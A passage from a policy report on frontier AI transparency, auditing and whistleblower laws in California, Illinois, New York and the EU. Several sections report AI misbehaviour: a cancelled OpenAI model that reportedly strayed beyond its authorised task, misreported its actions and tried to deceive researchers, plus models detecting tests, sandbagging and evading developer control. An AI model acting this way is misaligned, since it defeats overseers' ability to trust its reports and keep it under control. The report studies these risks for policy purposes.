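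A summary can arrive three months after the assessment, or later if the company sets a longer schedule that is still reasonable. The statutes do not say what the summary must contain, and they do not let the agency halt internal use if the summary alarms it. The public cannot check the summary, and an emergency management office needs staff who can recognise a weak assessment. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send summaries.

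The European code goes further in one respect, because its rule on acceptable risk covers development and internal use as well as release. However, the Model Report and its evidence are due only when a model goes on the market. If a company kept a model for its own use indefinitely, the AI Office would have the framework and the early notice but no Model Report. The state summaries would still be due, though they may be thin.

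New York could improve its summaries without a new law. Its office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for specific contents, or for notice before a company starts using a powerful new model extensively in-house. The California and Illinois acts give their agencies no comparable power, so the legislatures in those states would probably have to make the change.

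## How complete the reports have been, and who audits them

Researchers who have examined AI developers' safety documents have mostly found them vague. Most of this research covers the frameworks that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Evidence on reports about particular models comes more from individual cases, some of which are disputed.

### Scores for the frameworks

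Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded their reasoning and any supporting passage for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems.

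All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" rather than measurable criteria. They used phrases like "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as whether to pause development, which leaves little to enforce under the state laws.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it, and a company may do more than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than nuclear power.

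The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the testing companies do as well as the promises they make. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six subjects.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
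|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to transparency reports because they concern tests the companies ran on their main models. No company scored above C+. The reviewers criticised xAI for publishing nothing on whether its models could automate AI research, and for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the release decision.

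The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its index partly measures agreement with that position. One information-sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The grades also rely heavily on public evidence. Mistral, which came last, has signed the EU code and may have given the European AI Office documents that the reviewers never saw.

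Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a different measure, also found that transparency about foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### Changes that companies do not mention

A framework that looks adequate may become weaker within months. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what happens after a bad test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

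The company's account did not fully disclose 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. For 118 of these, it did not mention even the general subject. For the other 134, it gave enough information for a reader to know roughly where to look, but not what had happened.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of these 230 changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at a model that substantially speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. It reduced this to an optional clause on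 outside evaluation and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

Companies also added 173 new commitments, which are not counted in the 306, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. A weaker commitment can also be a reasonable correction, but readers cannot judge the reason for a change unless they know it happened.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall direction of the changes. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding, including for Anthropic's own frameworks, and the only human to check it was Zhu, who had also designed the coding rules. When other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed about what counted as partly announced, but they also found that most changes weakened commitments. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the unannounced share from 64% to 49%.

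SB 53 does not seem to have improved disclosure yet. The share of changes that went unannounced was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. A company can meet California's duty to justify a material change without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A *redline*, a copy with all the edits marked, would satisfy this. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes.

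### Late and missing reports in 2025

Before SB 53 took effect, companies decided for themselves when to report on a model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

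A frontier developer that published its report weeks after release would now break California law, but companies could still dispute some of these cases. A company might say that it offered an experimental version mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment. The reason OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 could also still be valid if the model fell below the computing threshold, and outsiders could rarely check whether it did.

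### The complaints that OpenAI broke SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

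The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop any such model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in testing. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had used substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

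Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The complaint is reasonable, because a rule does little to restrain a company that interprets it on the day it applies. But a court might well interpret OpenAI's own wording in its favor.

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. In it, the company said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of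 them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said that the new document explained how its practices matched the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

The second complaint looks stronger because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems not to have followed its framework. If it assigned them privately, SB 53 still required it to summarize the results for catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control.

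The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and neither complaint appears to have led to a public SB 53 case. In September the office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack, and the caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law.

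Both disputes began because the Midas Project, an outside group, could compare the releases with the published framework. The group could not see what OpenAI had done internally, but an auditor with access to the company's records could have checked that.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its own tests, the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

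Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so these were failings in the kind of work it was meant to do.

The case is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a commercially important release, but weaker evidence for the reporting laws. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, the state laws did not require it to publish anything about the tests the model failed. At most, California should have received a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public had only a few company statements and what reporters could find out.

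### Why an accurate report can mislead

A test result shows what the testers got a model to do, which may be less than it can do. Suppose a developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and the model completes 20. With better tools and ten attempts at each, it might complete 60. A report that the model completed 20 would be accurate, but a criminal with time to spare will get closer to 60.

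A model's safety can also depend on the software around it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares four set-ups, including direct questions to the model and a group of agents working together. It proposes that companies publish a table with one row for each safety measure and one column for each set-up. Model cards leave out this comparison, so a model that tested as safe when used as a chatbot may reach customers as an agent with access to their files.

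A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the test was running. Volkswagen's software was written to do this, but an AI model can develop such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Stelling and colleagues warn that models might also hide dangerous abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

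When the evidence has gaps, a company relies on its own judgement, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the company's high threshold for cybersecurity, but treated the model as if it did. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but accepted substitute tests as sufficient grounds for not adding the extra safeguards. Both decisions may have been right, but a reader of a summary would find it hard to tell how much depended on the one about autonomy.

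Longer forms will not solve this, because a developer could fill in every field about a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns that a high completeness score measures documentation, not the rigour of the testing. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine the tests, which has so far been rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks were limited, partly because there were no standardised external audits.

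### How the Illinois audit will work

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. California dropped its proposed audit requirement before SB 53 passed. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the Illinois rules apply only to large frontier developers.

A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. No state official has to approve the choice.

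Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. It also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed.

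The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations. But the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so on a literal reading the audit does not cover them.

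The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. If the framework allows release unless a model can design a new pathogen unaided, the auditor checks whether the developer tested for that and acted accordingly, but does not have to ask whether the threshold should have been lower. A developer could therefore pass easily with a weak framework or fail for missing a test required by a demanding one.

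Checking compliance will sometimes involve judging safety. Section 10 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may have to examine the evidence behind a claim that a model is safe. If a framework promises adequate testing, somebody has to judge whether the testing was adequate. A cautious auditor might avoid such questions, and the act has little detail on how thorough an audit must be.

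The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the model or interview staff. An auditor could argue that the model is necessary material, but it would be better to settle this in the contract.

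The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", list any material departures with the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must explain the method, disclose conflicts of interest and name the people involved, and the lead auditor must sign the report. These details would let an outsider tell whether the auditor investigated seriously or only read the developer's policies.

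Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that openness allows accountability but can also help people who want to cause harm. That risk is a good reason to keep instructions for an attack from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold an auditor's criticism from the attorney general.

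The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first public report could appear late in 2028 or even in 2029. By then, the models it covers may already have been in use for a year. A developer can face a civil penalty for failing to have an audit done or for breaking its own framework, but a critical report does not by itself stop a release.

An Illinois auditor could have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's risk tiers by looking for the assessments in the company's files. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the auditor could have established when OpenAI adopted its narrower reading of the framework, but a court would still have had to decide what the framework meant. Auditors will also need to keep old versions of each framework. Otherwise, as Zhu points out, they will accept every unannounced change as part of the baseline.

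### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators more access than the Illinois act requires. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic compared the staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

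| | Illinois audit | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Required from 2028 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Company's control over publication | Can redact on listed grounds | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

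Assessors inside a company can raise concerns before a release and notice problems that a yearly review of documents would miss, such as a team that keeps postponing a test. But Anthropic and OpenAI can end or narrow these arrangements when their agreements allow, and the state cannot compel them to continue. METR works with both companies, which suggests that few groups can do this work. Assessors also depend on staff who speak freely. The Associated Press reported that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October has linked the dismissal to communications with METR.

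A third arrangement covers more companies but is less well defined. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. The auditor deadline comes a year before the Illinois duty begins, so these audits could be useful practice if the companies publish enough for anyone to learn from them.

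### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois and in the voluntary arrangements, the company picks its own assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives good reason to worry about this.

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. Under these rules:

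- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technicians returned to some plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

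The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Illinois has adopted a small part of the package by banning payment that depends on the audit's result, but it has left out random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. A central fund to pay auditors would be fairly easy to add, because the act already makes large developers share the state's administrative costs. Random assignment would be harder with only a handful of qualified auditors.

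The Gujarat auditors also had an easier job, because they measured dust against a numerical limit and a second technician could repeat the measurement. An auditor deciding whether a company's safeguards match a loosely worded framework has much more room to be generous, and a second auditor could honestly disagree. AI audits therefore probably need more protection from commercial pressure than the pollution audits did. The state could still check part of each audit by hiring another group to rerun one safety test and comparing the results.

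### Objections to compulsory audits

Industry's usual objection is cost. One critic told Fortune (2026) that safety requirements such as extra staff, monitoring technology and review committees slow development and could form a "moat" that protects established companies from new ones. In a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI similarly warned that smaller companies should not carry burdens meant for larger ones. The concern is fair for AI regulation in general but much weaker for the Illinois audit, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 1% of its revenue. The main exception is a small developer with a rich parent company.

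Liability is a more serious concern, because a signed list of a company's departures from its own safety rules would be very useful to anyone suing it. The Illinois act does not let private people sue for breaches of the act itself, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Companies may respond by promising less, which would make their frameworks even vaguer. Auditors could also be sued if a model causes a disaster soon after they approve the company's controls. Legal protection for careful auditors might help, but complete immunity would remove one of their reasons to be careful. A clean report also has some value to the developer as evidence that it acted responsibly.

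The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. Financial auditing began with a similar problem. American laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits of public companies' accounts, but the accounting profession did not issue its first formal statement on auditing procedure until 1939, after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had not checked that its inventory existed. If AI auditing waits for perfect standards, it will probably not begin until after a comparable scandal. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028, which would also show where standards are most urgently needed.

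Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are poorly suited to a yearly audit. Once people run copies on their own computers, the developer cannot monitor how they use the model, restore safeguards they have removed or take the model back. An auditor who finds in December that the developer skipped a test in March can do nothing about the copies. Developers of such models may fairly object to rules that assume continuing control, but Illinois lets them write a framework that suits how they release models. The auditor can still check the tests and decision that preceded the release. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without relying on the developer's access rules, so the developer's safety claims are in some ways easier to verify. Because the model cannot be recalled, there is a strong argument for doing the outside check before release, which the Illinois act does not require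 for any model.

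## Which disclosures by AI workers the law protects

An auditor reads what a developer hands over, often months after the relevant decisions, while employees watch the tests as they run and hear the arguments about whether to release a model. The law can forbid employers to punish employees who come forward, though it cannot make them do so. A *whistleblower* is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger at work, and *retaliation* is punishment for reporting it, such as dismissal, demotion or interference with the person's next job.

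Whistleblower laws must specify whom they protect, what those people may report, how sure they must be, whom they may tell, what the employer must provide, and what remedies a worker has after retaliation. A worker who fails to meet one requirement often loses protection. For example, an engineer with good evidence of a danger may be protected when telling an attorney general but not when telling a newspaper.

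### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a suspected violation of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

Many of the dangers in AI come from legal conduct. Under the state frontier laws, a developer may release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, as long as the developer makes the required disclosures and its own framework allows the release. If an engineer reported such a release to the attorney general, section 1102.5 would protect the engineer only if they could reasonably point to a law that the company had broken.

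New York and Illinois had mostly closed the gap in protection for reports of dangerous but legal conduct before they passed any AI law. Their general whistleblower statutes also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. California closed the gap in 2025, but only for frontier AI and only for some employees.

### California's two levels of protection

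SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer must not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as the result of a catastrophic risk. Reports of such a danger are protected even if the company has broken no law.

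A *covered employee* is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this includes, and the courts may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI points out that one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property, so a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading could include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk.

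Section 1102.5 still protects other employees. They may report any breach of SB 53, because it is a state law, but they have no protection if they report a danger that breaks no law. Neither section covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

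To be protected, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is true. The employee does not have to prove the danger or turn out to be right, but a sensible person with the same information must be able to reach the same conclusion. Using the company's internal channel requires only good faith, meaning an honest belief that the report is true. The Institute for Law & AI warns that someone who makes an honest but poorly founded report through the channel has used it properly, yet has no claim under section 1107.1 if the company works out who made it and retaliates.

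SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Employees are protected if they report a breach of the law to the office, because it is a government agency, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

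All frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either with a permanent notice at work or in writing once a year. A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any actions taken in response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the workplace notices.

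The quarterly rule is useful because it makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them. The anonymity is less reliable. If only eight people ran a test, a report about it has at most eight likely sources, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company to try to identify who made the report. The law also requires only a "reasonable" process, so the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, might run the channel.

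Suppose a covered employee writes to the attorney general in March and the company dismisses them in April, citing poor performance. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is much higher than the usual civil one of more likely than not, and it matters because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

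The employee can also ask for a temporary court order, perhaps to get the job back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53 did not raise the penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation under the general law. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. By contrast, each breach of SB 53's reporting rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The main deterrent to retaliation is therefore a lawsuit by the employee, who can also claim damages.

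### Illinois: a narrow AI law beside a broad general one

Illinois's SB 315 copies much of section 1107.1, including the definition of a covered employee and the "reasonable cause" test. Its internal channel has the same anonymous reporting, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that California already requires, although DWT describes the channel as going beyond California's approach.

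SB 315 also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency agency, which receives the companies' incident reports. This is a real improvement, but the act is weaker in other respects. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the whistleblower section does not shift the burden of proof or provide for court orders or lawyers' fees. The act does not give private people a right to sue, and its main penalty clause does not mention retaliation or the failure to set up a reporting channel.

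The act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts any "covered employee report made under Section 30" from the state's freedom of information law, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 does not concern reports. Unless legislators correct this or another exemption applies, a whistleblower cannot be certain that the state will keep a report confidential.

These weaknesses matter less because workers can also use the state's general Whistleblower Act. Under the version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), which has applied since January 2025, any employee may report to a government agency or a supervisor what they believe in good faith to be a breach of state or federal law, or a substantial and specific danger. SB 315 adds a clause that expressly protects employees who report breaches of the AI law.

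A worker who wins under the general act can get reinstatement, back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in additional damages, legal costs and a $10,000 penalty payable to the worker. The attorney general can also sue the employer. An employer has a defence if it acted solely for reasons other than the worker's report, but this defence does not cover a company that dismissed someone partly because of a report.

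The act also covers many contractors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/5*, an employer can exclude a worker only if the worker is free from its control, does work that is outside its usual business or away from all its premises, and has an independent trade or business. A freelance tester who works in the developer's office under its direction would probably count as an employee.

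An Illinois safety engineer therefore has more protection under the general act than under the AI law. SB 315 mainly adds requirements for notices and an internal channel, and bars developers from using contracts or policies to block protected reports. The general act applies to employers with at least one employee in Illinois, so it may do little for staff who work in California, where most major developers are.

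### New York's general labour law

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. An early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have protected employees, corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a risk of critical harm, whether or not the employer was complying with the law. That version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

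Accounts differ on when this section was removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the March 2026 amendments removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), written in January, reports that an earlier amendment had already done so. It also reports the explanation given by the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, which believed that state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

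Bores is mostly right. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers current and former employees, as well as individuals working as independent contractors who have no employees of their own. They may report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without having to estimate whether the danger could kill more than 50 people.

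Employees may report dangerous activity to a supervisor or a *public body*, which includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, regulators and the police. Section 740 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in the activity, so an engineer could decline to switch off a safeguard. Courts can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

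The main disadvantage is that an employee normally has to raise the problem with a supervisor first and allow a reasonable time to correct it. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger, a supervisor who already knows and will not act, and a reasonable fear that the company would destroy evidence. An employee who misjudges an exception and goes straight to the state could lose protection. New York also does not require an anonymous channel, and a court can order a worker to pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

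### Europe and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Workers claim their rights under the national laws that implement the directive, so the procedures and penalties vary between countries.

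The directive protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former workers, job applicants, and staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of a whistleblower's report. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with SB 53 and notes that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. A company could therefore punish a whistleblower through a spouse's job.

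To be protected, a worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The worker may go to an authority without telling the employer first. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. If an employer acts against a worker who made a report, the court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. Workers cannot sign these rights away.

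In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online tool for reports about developers of general-purpose AI models. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the Office can send them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

Like California's general law, the EU directive covers breaches and not dangers as such. The gap is smaller in practice, because a developer that knew of a serious systemic risk and did nothing would probably be breaking Article 55 of the AI Act, and a worker could report the danger as a breach. The directive also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. The argument for protection is weaker when a model is not yet on the market, because the Act may not apply to it.

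A worker's location can remove much of this protection. An engineer in San Francisco might use the AI Office's tool to report that an American company had broken the AI Act. California's general law covers breaches of American federal, state and local rules, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. European protection would be hard to enforce against a Californian employer, so anonymity might be the engineer's only real defence.

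### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would set a national rule. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. It does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three problems: a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or catastrophic. Breaking SB 53 would not count by itself, because the first category is limited to federal law, but the underlying danger might.

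Protected disclosures include those made to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company who can act on the report. A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would follow the rules for airline workers, which resemble California's. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, including legal costs.

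No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration. The bill does not require companies to set up an internal channel, so it would supplement SB 53 rather than fully replace it.

### The answers compared

The table combines each state's AI law with its general whistleblower law.

| | California | Illinois | New York | European Union | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
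| Status in December 2026 | In force | General act in force; SB 315 from 1 January 2027 | In force | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Proposed |
| Whom it protects | Employees; only covered employees for lawful dangers | Employees and many contractors | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Almost anyone with a work connection, and relatives at risk | Current and former employees and contractors |
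| What they may report | Lawbreaking; catastrophic dangers | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific dangers | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Federal lawbreaking; neglected dangers; security lapses |
| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause; good faith for the internal channel | Good faith under the general act; reasonable cause under SB 315 | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
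| Whom they may tell | Attorney general, federal authority, managers; other agencies for lawbreaking | Government agencies, courts, managers | Managers first, usually; then public bodies | Employer or authority; the public in some cases | Regulators, police, Congress, managers |
| What the employer must provide | Notices; anonymous channel at large developers | The same, under SB 315 | Notices | Internal channel at companies with 50 or more workers | No channel |
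| Remedy after retaliation | Damages, court orders, fees; penalty up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, back pay, fees; $10,000 penalty | Reinstatement, back pay, fees; penalty up to $10,000; punitive damages | Compensation and penalties under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, fees |

### How a disclosure duty narrows the gap

The reporting duties give employees more breaches to report. Suppose a large developer in California finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. If it publicly claims that the model cannot do this, it has probably made a materially false statement. If it leaves the finding out of its transparency report, it has probably failed to summarise its risk assessment properly. Any employee can report either breach under section 1102.5, even a salesperson who happened to see the results.

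If the company instead publishes an accurate summary and releases the model as its framework allows, it has broken no law. The danger is the same, but only covered employees may safely report it. The duty therefore helps staff expose dishonesty much more than recklessness, and it helps them less when the framework is vague.

Similarly, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident to the state on time may report that failure. But the company's own report is confidential, so employees may not know whether it exists. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies therefore have a reason to tell employees when they have filed one, since an employee who doesn't know may go to the attorney general unnecessarily.

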